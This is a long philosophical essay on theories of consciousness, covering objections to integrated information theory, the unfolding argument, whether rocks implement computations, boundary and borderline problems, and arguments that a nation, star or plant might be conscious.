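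Other writers also doubt that such intuitions can refute IIT. Pautz (2018) does not regard the objection as decisive, since IIT's defenders can accept the seemingly absurd result as a discovery. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that a surprising prediction can show a theory to be false only if there is something independent to compare it with.

Aaronson also complains that Tononi relies on common sense when it suits him. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, but people who lose it remain conscious. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum consists of modules with few connections between them, and Tononi counts the explanation as a success. But if we can't assume that a grid is unconscious, Aaronson asks, how does Tononi know that the cerebellum doesn't have an experience of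 its own, which the rest of the brain can't report?

Tononi could reply that he needs only the weaker claim that the cerebellum contributes little to the *patient's* experience, and her reports are good evidence for that. IIT gains some support from explaining why the cerebellum contributes little, but evidence from human brains leaves open whether phi is enough for consciousness in other systems. Even Aaronson allows that a high phi might be one necessary condition among several.

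Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid easier to imagine. Someone looking at a blank wall is aware of many locations at once, and of which are close together or far apart. He argues that something physical must account for all these relations, and that a grid could do so. Aaronson replies that a rope also looks as if it has locations in a definite order, yet IIT implies that a line of gates is not conscious. He adds that a person's experience of a wall is different from an experience had by the wall itself. The grid Tononi has in mind, though, is in the viewer's brain, where some areas of cortex are laid out like maps. Such a grid might explain how space looks to someone who is already conscious, but that gives us no reason to think that a grid outside a brain has any experience.

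### More divisions than anyone can check

Even someone who accepts IIT can seldom use it to find out whether a particular system is conscious. Calculating phi requires finding the division of the system that makes the least difference, which means comparing all of them. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 two-way divisions, so each added part roughly doubles the number to compare.

Three parts can be divided into two groups in 3 ways. The 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can be divided in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. A computer that checked a billion billion divisions every second would take about 10⁵⁵ times the present age of the universe to check them all, and that would give phi for only one set of neurons. The exclusion rule requires repeating this calculation for every overlapping set, and for larger and smaller units, such as groups of neurons or molecules, to find where phi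 is highest.

Φ also depends on what each part would do in states that it may never enter. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five units. In one version a unit is off but could switch on, and in another it is permanently stuck off. A recording of the network's activity at that moment would be identical in both cases, but only the working unit contributes to the network's causal structure. Φ is 10.79 when all five units work and that unit is on, and 3.31 when it is stuck off. To analyse a star this way, an astronomer would have to know how each region would respond to every possible disturbance.

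None of this makes IIT false, because a quantity can be real even if nobody can calculate it. Some of IIT's conclusions also don't require a full calculation. A *feed-forward* network, in which signals travel only from input to output, has a phi of exactly zero because one can always divide it without affecting anything upstream. For brains, researchers use rough substitutes for phi, such as the perturbational complexity index, but these may be poor guides to phi in other systems.

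### The unfolding argument

Even if someone could calculate a system's phi, she would still have to check whether phi correlates with experience. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, points out that we have no independent "consciousness-meter" for testing a theory. In the same year, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the *unfolding argument*, which they take to show that people's reports of their experience cannot test a theory either.

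The argument relies on the fact that one can replace a feedback loop with a chain of copies. Imagine a device that tells you whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses. An engineer could build it from a single cell that feeds its output back into itself. If xₜ is 1 when a pulse arrives at step t and 0 otherwise, the state of the cell is

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ.

For three steps, she could use a row of cells instead, in which each passes its result to the next and nothing travels back:

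s₃ = (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃.

Both devices produce the same output for every sequence of three pulses. The row needs another cell for each further step, so unfolding a large system over a long time would take an enormous amount of hardware. But the same method works for far more complicated systems. According to *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), a feed-forward system with zero phi can perfectly reproduce the inputs and outputs of any conscious system that has feedback.

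Suppose somebody unfolded a woman's brain. The resulting network would produce the same reports she would have, including complaints of a headache and claims to be conscious, but IIT implies that it would feel nothing. An experimenter who relied on reports would get identical results from both, and so could never confirm that only the woman was conscious. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT and similar theories are either false or outside science.

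IIT's defenders accept the facts about unfolding but reject the conclusion. Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits that each open a gate after eight coins. All three have three internal units and go through matching sequences of eight states. But the first has a Φ of 21.01, the second has 3.64, and the third does not count as a single whole because part of it is purely feed-forward. According to IIT, consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, so systems with the same behaviour can differ in experience.

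Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied to Doerig's team in 2019 that the science of consciousness should go beyond functionalism and behaviourism. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (2021), Ellia, Hendren and colleagues similarly argue that it is a mistake to assume science can account only for objective properties, since experience is subjective and still needs explaining. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2021 that first-person experience cannot rescue the theory. One difficulty is that a scientist can share what she finds by introspection only by reporting it, and her unfolded copy would give the same report.

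A more modest defence of IIT is that nobody has an unfolded brain. Researchers test IIT on people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and it could fail those tests. For instance, it would be evidence against IIT if phi were high in dreamless sleep and low in waking people. This answers the objection that no experiment could count against IIT, but it doesn't support IIT's claims about machines, which experiments on people don't test.

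Kleiner and Hoel show that the difficulty extends beyond IIT. To test a theory of consciousness, an experimenter *predicts* a system's experience by applying the theory to data about its internal workings, and *infers* its experience from its reports or other behaviour. If the prediction and the inference disagree, the theory has failed.

Suppose a theory's prediction about what a person experiences agrees with what we infer from their reports. Now replace the person's brain with a system that gives the same reports but works so differently inside that the theory predicts a different experience. The inference stays the same, so it no longer agrees with the prediction. If prediction and inference are independent, any theory that makes even minimally informative predictions has a possible counterexample of this kind. Making predictions depend strictly on reports, as a behaviourist does, would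 avoid the problem, but then the prediction and the inference could never disagree, and no experiment could refute the theory.

This dilemma assumes that the experimenter trusts the substitute's reports as much as the original's. In practice, people consider where a report comes from, and they trust a patient's account of her feelings more than a chatbot's. So an experimenter might reasonably ignore the unfolded network's reports. But she would need a reason that did not come from the theory she was testing. The network's lack of feedback would not be an adequate reason, because she is trying to find out whether feedback matters.

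### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The argument about testability became a public quarrel in 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. In March 2025 a group of critics repeated the charge in a *Nature Neuroscience* comment, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, arguing that nobody could test the theory's core claims even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that IIT makes testable predictions, and that the attack reflected a crisis in the functionalist approach that IIT challenges.

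Weeks later, a large team called the Cogitate Consortium published a test in *Nature* that supporters of IIT and global workspace theory had helped design. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the team did not find this. Global workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and the team mostly did not find that either. Both theories did better on some of their other predictions.

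The experiment shows that part of what IIT's supporters claim about the brain can be refuted, which counts against calling the whole theory untestable. It provides little evidence about whether grids and computers are conscious. Supporters could drop the prediction about synchronisation without changing the definition of phi, and confirming the prediction would not have shown that phi is enough for consciousness outside a brain.

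No consensus had formed by 2026. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), Chandaria and colleagues cite the critics' comment and Tononi's reply, as well as papers for and against the unfolding argument. They treat the causal structure that IIT describes as one of five levels of organisation on which consciousness might depend. The others are behaviour, computation, the workings of a living organism, and an organism's interaction with its environment.

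### Other physical criteria

The physicist Max Tegmark challenged Aaronson to support his doubts about IIT with a calculation. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark proposes that being conscious might be like being liquid. A single water molecule isn't liquid, and many different substances can be, because liquidity depends on how particles are arranged and behave together. On this hypothesis, conscious matter would have to store a great deal of information, process it, integrate it into a whole, and remain largely independent of its surroundings. He adds that an evolved conscious system would mainly record information useful to it.

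Tegmark extends Tononi's idea of integration to quantum physics, but integration is only one of his conditions. A memory chip stores plenty of information without integrating it, and a hot gas retains little information. The conditions can also conflict. Tegmark estimated that a simple model of memory with as many neurons as a human brain could hold only about 37 bits of integrated information, which seems far too little for even a single glance at a room. His proposal is best understood as a research programme. It gives no threshold above which matter is conscious, and it leaves the problem of showing that these properties are sufficient for consciousness.

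In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth defends a form of biological naturalism on which only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He first questions *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. A computation, in Alan Turing's sense, applies a finite set of rules to symbols. The order of the steps matters but their timing does not, so a computer could pause for a year halfway through a sum and still get the right answer. But brains also depend on exact timing, on continuous electrical fields and on chemicals that diffuse through tissue. A computer can usually simulate these processes only approximately, and, as with Searle's stomach, simulating a process does not always reproduce it.

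These differences show that consciousness might not be computation, but they leave open whether timing or electrical fields matter for experience. Both might matter only for how human brains happen to work.

Seth's positive case begins with the brain's role in keeping a body alive, which it does partly by predicting and adjusting things like heart rate and temperature. Seth has long argued that we experience this regulation as emotions and as the basic feeling of being a self. The regulation extends down to cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. People can move a program from one computer to another, but a brain may have no program that could be separated from its living material. Seth doesn't appeal to a special life force or think that life has to be based on carbon, so he expects machines to become better candidates for consciousness as they become more like brains or living things.

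This reasonably explains why animals' experiences are so often about hunger, pain and fear. It is less clear why experience should require a living body. Kidneys and intestines also help keep a body alive, and most people doubt that they feel anything. Seth can accept this because he does not claim that life is sufficient for experience. But he still has to explain what self-maintenance contributes to experience that nothing else could. And, as McClelland objects, nobody has yet explained why any biological process should feel like something.

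The table applies these criteria to four candidates. Several entries are inferences from the theories, because no one has carried out the calculations.

| Criterion | Human brain | Conventional digital computer | Large grid of logic gates | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT (highest phi among overlapping sets) | Conscious when awake or dreaming | Experiences nothing, or almost nothing, whatever program it runs | Conscious, possibly more so than a brain | Unknown, but random motion of its particles would favour small units over a single large one |
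| Tegmark's state of matter | Conscious | Uncertain, because its information may not be integrated | Integrated, but may not meet the other conditions | Probably not conscious, because hot gas stores little lasting information |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Conscious | Not conscious, because it is not alive | Not conscious, because it is not alive | Not conscious, unless a star could count as alive |
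| Computational functionalism | Conscious | Conscious if it runs the right program | Conscious only if it carries out the right computation | Conscious only if it carries out the right computation |

IIT separates the computer from the grid even if both contain the same kind of gates, because it considers only how the gates are connected. Seth's criterion gives the same answer for both. The last row assumes there is a definite fact about which computation a physical system carries out, which some philosophers deny.

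## Is there always a fact to be known?

Nobody knows whether Julius Caesar had an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, but he must have had one or the other. There may be no fact about whether he was bald. If he had a few thousand hairs left, somebody could have counted them all and still found no definite answer, because nothing fixes how few hairs make a man bald. Philosophers call this *indeterminacy*. A minority of them, including Timothy Williamson, think "bald" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, so they regard this as a kind of ignorance too.

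Someone unsure whether a snail is conscious can divide her confidence between "conscious" and "not conscious". If she suspects there may be no fact to know, she needs a third option. She might, for example, give 30 per cent to "conscious", 50 per cent to "not conscious" and 20 per cent to "no fact either way". If there is no answer, better evidence about the snail will never produce one. There might be no answer because nothing settles what a system computes, where it begins and ends, or whether its processes amount to experience.

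### Can a rock run a program?

Computational functionalists think a system is conscious if it carries out the right computation, so their view works only if there is a fact about which computation a system carries out. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple type.

A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. One such automaton alternates between two states, A and B. Suppose a clock passes through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the clock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. If we define A as "1 or 2" and B as "3 or 4", the same clock has gone through A, A, B, B. We can group the positions however we like because the clock never returns to an earlier one.

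Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through Putnam's seven-minute example. Gravity and radiation from outside keep changing an object such as a rock, so its exact state never repeats. We can therefore match its seven one-minute stages to any seven steps of any automaton, and a longer period to a longer run. If running the right automaton were enough to produce a mind, the rock would have every mind that can be produced this way.

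John Searle reached a similar conclusion, with less detail, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. He expected a stricter definition of computation could block this result. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone calls it, but on Searle's view a voltage represents a 1 only because an engineer has decided it does.

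### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers replies that an object does not run a program just by going through the right states once. A pocket calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 is adding only if it would also have shown 5 for 2 + 3. A videotape of the calculator shows the same 4, but pressing different keys would not change its answer. Putnam's rock is like the videotape. Slightly different weather would have sent it into other states, and nothing in it corresponds to the parts of the program that the actual run did not use.

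Chalmers goes on to show that this requirement is not enough on its own. Suppose the automaton takes no input, and an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, which we can match to any of the automaton's states that the actual run left out. The object then meets every requirement about what would have happened, so a slightly weaker form of Putnam's result still holds.

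Adding inputs makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. Imagine two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive, but one of them first works out whether the number is prime. If the simpler machine also has a dial and keeps a record of everything it receives, we can match the states of its record to the states of the prime-testing machine. By the definition so far, the simpler machine would also be testing for primes.

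Chalmers therefore adds a condition about parts. The total state of a brain or computer consists of the states of many components, each of which affects some of the others. To run a program with that structure, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and every combination of component states must lead to the right next combination, including combinations that never occur.

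In theory, a system could still meet the definition without really running the program, but each component would have to record what every component had been doing. With three components, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as they were at the start, and the system would be larger than the known universe. Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts such a system as running the program. But no rock or wall comes close to meeting the definition, so the argument that functionalism implies they all have minds fails.

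### One device, two computations

Even after the repair, a system can carry out more than one computation. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electrical gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high (above 5 volts) if both inputs are high, low (below 2.5 volts) if both are low, and in between otherwise. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1.

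| Inputs | Output | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Low, middling | Middling | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Middling | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Middling, middling | Middling | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Middling, high | Middling | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

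With the higher threshold, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. With the lower threshold, it outputs 1 when either input is 1, so it computes OR. Both descriptions correctly predict what the gate would do with inputs it never receives. Shagrir argues that a large machine built from such gates could carry out two different, equally complex computations at once. If each computation were enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds, and one might see a red ball where the other saw a blue one.

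*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses a similar AND/OR example to argue that computation always depends on an observer's interpretation and so cannot be the basis of consciousness. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the gate responds in both of the ways in the table whether or not anyone has chosen a threshold. An observer can choose which response to describe, but can't make the gate add up a list of prices by interpreting it that way. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter might have two minds, and compares this to a computer running two programs.

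In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) separate the labels people put on a system from the way its parts affect one another. The same voltage recording could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for stock-market prices, depending on the code, but whether a voltage opens the next gate in a circuit doesn't depend on any code. In their view, a computation matters to consciousness only if it stays the same when someone relabels the states and shows up in how the system responds to interference.

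Their requirements easily handle the simplest version of the AND/OR example. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns any AND gate into an OR gate without changing its physical behaviour, so the two differ only in their labels. Shagrir's gate is harder, because the two thresholds group the voltages differently. Ma and Kanai would choose the grouping based on the system's own behaviour, for instance by measuring how much information each present state gives about the next one. This would still not explain why experience should correspond to the more informative grouping.

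Brains may leave less room for rival groupings than toy examples do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Abandoning functionalism* made this point about the functions a human brain performs. It is plausible because a second reading would have to fit billions of interacting parts, but nobody has shown that only one reading fits.

### Does it matter what would have happened?

Chalmers's repair depends on events that do not occur, which makes some philosophers doubt that computation could produce experience. Suppose that part of a woman's brain stays inactive for a minute while she looks at the sky. Blocking a connection to that part would change how she would have reacted to a loud noise, and so, strictly, it would change which computation her brain carries out. But if no noise comes, everything that actually happens in her brain is the same with or without the block. Tim Maudlin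 found it implausible in 1989 that the block could change what she experienced. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the general point that what a system computes depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, while what a person is feeling now does not seem to.

Bishop uses this to argue against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. If only actual events matter to experience, a rock that happens to go through the right sequence of states for a minute has all it needs for a minute of experience, so Putnam's problem returns.

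Functionalists can answer that a disposition is a present fact about a thing. A glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it, and a brain with a working connection differs physically from a brain with a blocked one. Defenders of IIT already accept something similar, since a unit that is off but could switch on adds to Φ in their calculations. Both sides still rely on intuition about whether such a difference could affect experience. But a functionalist who gives up on dispositions has no good way left to exclude the rock.

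Percy (2024) concludes that it is hard to defend any of the computational theories he examined without weakening one of three claims: that the computation makes a causal difference, that it could run on any suitable material, and that only some things are conscious. He thinks certain complex algorithms might avoid this problem, though none that anyone has specified so far.

*Computation in Context* (2024) offers a different defence, arguing that statements about what a system computes can be informative relative to a context, even if every system computes everything in some context. This may be all that engineers and brain scientists need. It is not enough for consciousness, because whether a patient is in pain does not depend on the context in which somebody describes her brain.

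Anyone who claims that a star is conscious because of what it computes should say which regions of the star correspond to which parts of the program, and how those regions would respond if disturbed. Without that account, a correspondence between the star's plasma and brain activity is no evidence of a mind, because a similar correspondence exists for any rock. Even with it, a second computation may fit the star equally well, in which case "the star computes X" is true but incomplete.

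### Sophisticated computation everywhere

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram has long held a view that sounds like Putnam's. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, natural processes such as the flow of air in a storm generally perform computations as sophisticated as any in a brain. In *What Is Consciousness?*, Wolfram (2021) recalls that he used to equate intelligence with this sophistication. He thought it reasonable to say that the weather has a mind of its own, and he assumed that consciousness was equally widespread.

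The objections to Putnam don't apply to his principle, because it concerns how air behaves and not how somebody labels it. But the weather can be as sophisticated as a brain without doing what a brain does, just as two equally powerful computers can run different programs, one predicting tides and the other playing chess. If consciousness requires a particular computation, the principle gives no reason to think a storm is conscious.

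Wolfram now thinks consciousness requires something narrower. A brain takes in many signals at once and reduces them to a single sequence of definite thoughts. He calls this a "step down" from what nature does in general, because the brain ignores most of the detail to get a coherent thread of experience. The atmosphere is sophisticated, but its activity happens everywhere at once and nothing seems to combine it into a single thread. He is less sure about the immune system, which he thinks has some kind of thread.

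On this account, size matters too. Light crosses a room in nanoseconds, while a brain works in milliseconds, so we can treat everything we see as happening at one moment. But light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross the Earth, so a planet-sized brain could not synchronize all its parts at the speed of human thought, though it might do so more slowly.

Wolfram presents these as preliminary ideas, and they amount to a proposed definition. A computer's processor also reduces many signals to one sequence of steps, and he gives no evidence that doing so feels like anything. His change of mind is useful mainly because it separates the claim that the weather contains plenty of computation from the claim that it contains a subject of experience. People easily confuse the two, but the first may be true without the second.

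### Where does one subject end?

Suppose a woman is listening to a friend who has a headache. She hears his voice and sees his face in a single experience, but his headache is not part of it. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) distinguish two questions about her experience. The *binding problem* is how billions of separate neurons can produce one experience. The *boundary problem*, which Gregg Rosenberg first set out in detail in 1998, is why that experience stops where it does, at the scale of roughly one brain.

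Physical influence does not stop there. The friend's neurons move his tongue, his tongue moves the air, and the air moves her eardrums and changes the firing of her neurons. Some 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of her brain, whereas only sound and light connect her to him. That difference is enormous, but it is one of degree. If engineers joined the two brains with one artificial fibre, then a thousand, then 200 million, nothing in the physics would mark the point at which two subjects became one.

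The same difficulty arises inside her head, where any of many overlapping sets of neurons could be the one having her experience. IIT's exclusion rule selects one by stipulation, and most other theories have no rule for choosing.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the brain's electromagnetic field might supply real boundaries, because a field's shape can close off some of its regions from one another. This gives researchers something physical to look for, but they would still need a reason to think experience follows those boundaries. Fields with complicated shapes also occur in many places outside brains.

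Panpsychists face a related difficulty, the *combination problem*. Chalmers asks how, if every particle has a little experience, the experiences of quarks and photons add up to the experience of a human being. Goff traces the problem to a passage by William James, who thought that a hundred feelings packed as closely together as possible would each remain separate. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stood and however hard each thought of his word, nobody would be thinking of the whole sentence.

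If the twelve men told one another their words, each would know the sentence, but this wouldn't create a thirteenth mind, belonging to the group, that also knew it. Similarly, the woman and her friend can both understand their conversation without the pair being a third subject that understands it.

Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism’s Combination Problem Is a Problem for Everyone*, points out that other views have to explain combination as well. Whatever neurons are like, any view has to explain how seeing a face and hearing a voice come to belong to one experience. She suggests that we don't know some key facts about how minds combine, which would let a panpsychist keep her view without a solution. This is a fair defence, though panpsychists do have the extra task of explaining how small subjects could make up a larger one. It also leaves them with very little to say about particular candidates.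 Someone who believes that every particle in a star has experience, but doesn't know how experiences combine, can't tell whether the star itself has experience.

Most ordinary objects have fuzzy edges. Few people think there is a hidden fact about whether a particular droplet belongs to a cloud. If conscious subjects are like clouds in this way, there may sometimes be no fact about how many there are. This would not cast doubt on the friend's headache, which hurts no matter which set of neurons we call its owner, but it would affect questions about large or scattered candidates. Anyone assessing such a candidate should say exactly which parts it includes, and should separate the claim that there is experience somewhere in it from the claim that the whole has an experience. If small changes to the boundary would change the answer, and nothing in nature favours one boundary, they should not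 insist on a yes or a no.

### Borderline experience

Even when a system is well defined and its organisation is known, it might be indeterminate whether it has any experience. In such a borderline case, neither "it has experience" nor "it has none" would be definitely true. Schwitzgebel argued in 2023 that borderline cases almost certainly exist. Faint or confused experience, such as hearing a barely audible hum, doesn't count as borderline in this sense, because it is still experience.

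He argues by elimination. A line of a woman's ancestors, each the parent of the next, stretches back to a single-celled organism. Perhaps all of them were conscious, including the single cell, or perhaps none was until humans appeared, or perhaps some parent with no experience at all had a child with experience. If we reject all three possibilities, the line must include a stretch where it is indeterminate whether the ancestors were conscious.

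Few people will accept that experience began with humans, since that excludes apes and dogs. A panpsychist will accept that every ancestor in the line was conscious. Everyone else has to accept either that consciousness began suddenly or that some ancestors were borderline cases. A sudden start seems arbitrary, because parents and children differ only slightly, and the features that most theories connect with consciousness come in degrees. For example, a brain can broadcast information to more or fewer of its processes and represent its own states more or less fully.

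The usual objection is that experience, unlike baldness, must be either present or absent. We can easily picture a borderline case of baldness, but when we try to picture a borderline case of experience, we imagine a hazy experience, which is still an experience.

Schwitzgebel answers that this test is unfair. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining what it is like, and only a definite experience has a definite answer to that. We could not remember or introspect a borderline state as borderline either, since what we found would be a definite experience. So we should expect to fail to imagine borderline states whether or not they exist.

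This reply removes most of the support for the objection, but it doesn't explain what a borderline state would be. Opponents can also argue that small causes sometimes have sudden effects. Water freezes abruptly, and in some experiments a slightly stronger picture sets off a burst of activity across the whole brain. But both processes take time and spread from part to part, so they have intermediate stages on a fine enough scale. A materialist therefore has good reason to expect borderline cases, but a dualist doesn't have to, because she can believe in a law of nature under which experience begins at an exact point.

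A creature with a rudimentary nervous system, perhaps including the garden snail, might be a borderline case, neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. A borderline case must have, to an intermediate degree, some of the features that make clear cases clear. Unless we have reason to think a star does, our uncertainty about whether it is conscious is ordinary ignorance, however baffling we find the question.

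### No fact about some animals

David Papineau has argued since the early 2000s that indeterminacy may also come from our concept of experience. We learn what pain is by having it, and we think of it as *this* feeling. In us, pain's nerve tissue and its pattern of causes and effects always occur together, and Block argued that we can't find out which of them pain depends on. Papineau thinks nothing in how we use the concept determines which of the two it refers to, so there may be nothing to find out. This could apply to an octopus as much as to an android.

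People resist this because they feel that the octopus must either be in pain or not. Papineau replies that they are imagining pain as something over and above the physical facts. A materialist does not believe in anything extra, so once she knows which physical properties the octopus shares with us, she has no further fact to wonder about. His argument gives a dualist no reason to agree, since she thinks there is a further fact.

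Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 book on human and animal minds, starting from global workspace theory. In an adult human, broadcasting makes information available to speech, planning, memory and reflection at once. Other mammals and birds have only some of these abilities. Carruthers thinks that to apply our first-person concept of experience to a mouse, we would have to ask whether we would recognise the mouse's state as an experience if it occurred in us. But it would no longer be the same state in a human mind, so the question has no answer. He adds that this should not trouble us, because a description of how the mouse's mind works leaves nothing out.

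Many people will find the last claim the hardest to accept, because how much a mouse matters seems to depend on whether it suffers, and a description of its abilities seems to leave that out. Carruthers can reply that the mouse still avoids injury and has needs that others can frustrate, and that people may care about those things. One can also accept his theory of human consciousness but reject his claim about the concept, by holding that "experience" refers to a natural kind that mice may or may not share.

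Neither argument makes every question about consciousness indeterminate. Papineau's applies to beings that have some of the properties that go together in humans and lack others. If a star has none of them, his view implies that it is not conscious. If it had the pattern found in human brains but not the tissue, we should describe it that way without adding a verdict about whether it has experiences.

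Illusionists go further and deny that either stars or humans have phenomenal consciousness in the usual sense. The remaining question, in their view, is which systems generate the impression of having it. A system could do this partly, or in a way only distantly like ours, so the question need not have a sharp answer. But researchers could in principle answer it by studying the mechanisms that produce the impression.

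### Attribution as a choice

The essayist Brian Tomasik thinks that judging whether something is conscious always involves a decision. On his website Reducing Suffering, he describes consciousness as something we attribute to a physical system when we take a "phenomenal stance" towards it. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) treats consciousness as intrinsic to computation. Since he regards all physical processes as computations, he accepts a kind of panpsychism. According to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with him, he thinks everything fits the concept of consciousness to some degree, and features such as the ability to learn from reward make a system fit it better.

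This seems to bring back the claim that a rock runs every program. Tomasik suggests weighing interpretations of a system by how simple and reliable they are and how well they apply in other circumstances. Suppose an interpretation loses half its weight for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. Interpreting a clock as producing an arbitrary sequence of 1,000 As and Bs takes a list of about 1,000 digits, one for each step, so the interpretation's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The clock contributes almost nothing to the sequence, because the list contains all of it. Describing a calculator as adding numbers takes far fewer digits than listing every sum it could do, so this interpretation keeps much more of its weight.

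The method gives sensible results in such cases, but nothing in physics requires that particular penalty or any other. Tomasik can accept this, because he thinks that how we conceptualise consciousness is partly a matter of taste. But it doesn't seem to be a matter of taste in one's own case. A man with a headache does not stop hurting when somebody adopts a different stance towards his brain. Tomasik's view is easier to believe for illusionists, who already think there is no further inner quality for the stance to leave out.

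If he is right, a person who calls a star very slightly conscious is saying how well the star fits a concept, not predicting a faint feeling that a better instrument might detect. Her answer depends on weights she has chosen, and she should state them, because someone else could agree with her about every physical fact and still reasonably give a different answer.

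## How strong are the cases for a nation, a star and a plant?

Some writers have argued seriously that the United States, the Sun and plants may be conscious. The case for the United States rests on what it does, the case for the Sun on its electromagnetic fields, and the case for plants on how they behave and signal.

### From rabbits to the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) treats the United States as a single scattered object with people among its parts. He claims that if materialism is true, this object probably has its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its citizens. He does not argue that materialism is true.

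He starts with the rabbit and the Sirian supersquid, which he thinks a materialist should count as conscious, the rabbit for its biology and the supersquid for its behaviour. He then imagines the supersquid detaching its tentacles, which hold most of its brain. The tentacles swim across the sea, exchanging light signals almost as fast as when they were attached, and the squid goes on thinking and talking as before. It would be odd to say that its experience stopped when the tentacles came off, so a conscious being need not be in one piece.

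Another of his aliens, the Antarean anthead, looks like a woolly mammoth, enjoys Shakespeare and sometimes wins political office. It thinks roughly ten times more slowly than we do. Instead of neurons, it has ten million insects in its head and hump. Each insect has its own nervous system, and none knows who Shakespeare was. If the anthead is conscious, a conscious being can have animals as its parts.

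These aliens are much cleverer than they need to be for his purpose, so he adds the squidbit, which has detachable limbs like a supersquid but is only about as clever as a rabbit. He thinks anyone who credits rabbits with experience should credit squidbits too. A materialist who agrees so far accepts that a fairly stupid being can be conscious even if it is scattered in space and has animals as parts. She must then decide whether the United States has whatever else consciousness requires.

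Materialists usually say that brains are special because they process a great deal of information and use it to respond flexibly to the world. For the amount of information, Schwitzgebel compares connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ altogether. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, the number of connections is

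3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

The match is less close than it looks, because each eye compresses its signals into roughly a million nerve fibres before they reach the brain. Counting fibres instead of cells gives 10¹², a hundred times fewer. But a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons, so if mice are conscious, a shortfall of this size need not rule out consciousness.

Schwitzgebel agrees that a large quantity of information is not enough, since a huge computer download presumably involves no experience. The information also has to guide behaviour, and he thinks it does in the United States. The army goes round mountains to avoid crashing into them. The Census Bureau counts the population, and the State Department announces the country's position to other nations. Farmers, hauliers and doctors keep people fed and healthy. He sees at least as much intelligence and self-monitoring in the country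 as in a small mammal.

An outside observer, such as the planet-sized alien he imagines, could detect all this activity but no experience. Official statements would not help the observer much. If a president declares that the nation is grieving, the words were probably chosen by a speechwriter who knows about grief from her own life. She would have written the same speech whether or not the nation felt anything.

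The step from rabbits to squidbits is also weaker than it looks, because a squidbit has neither the rabbit's biology nor the supersquid's eloquence. Schwitzgebel could answer that a squidbit is built like a supersquid, much as a rabbit is built like a human, so the supersquid's eloquence supports the view that squidbits have experiences. But this answer doesn't help the case for the United States, because no known nation writes about its dreams in words that its citizens did not supply. That case therefore depends on the claim that information processing and self-monitoring are enough for consciousness in any substrate. A functionalist may accept that claim, but research on humans and rabbits can't establish it.

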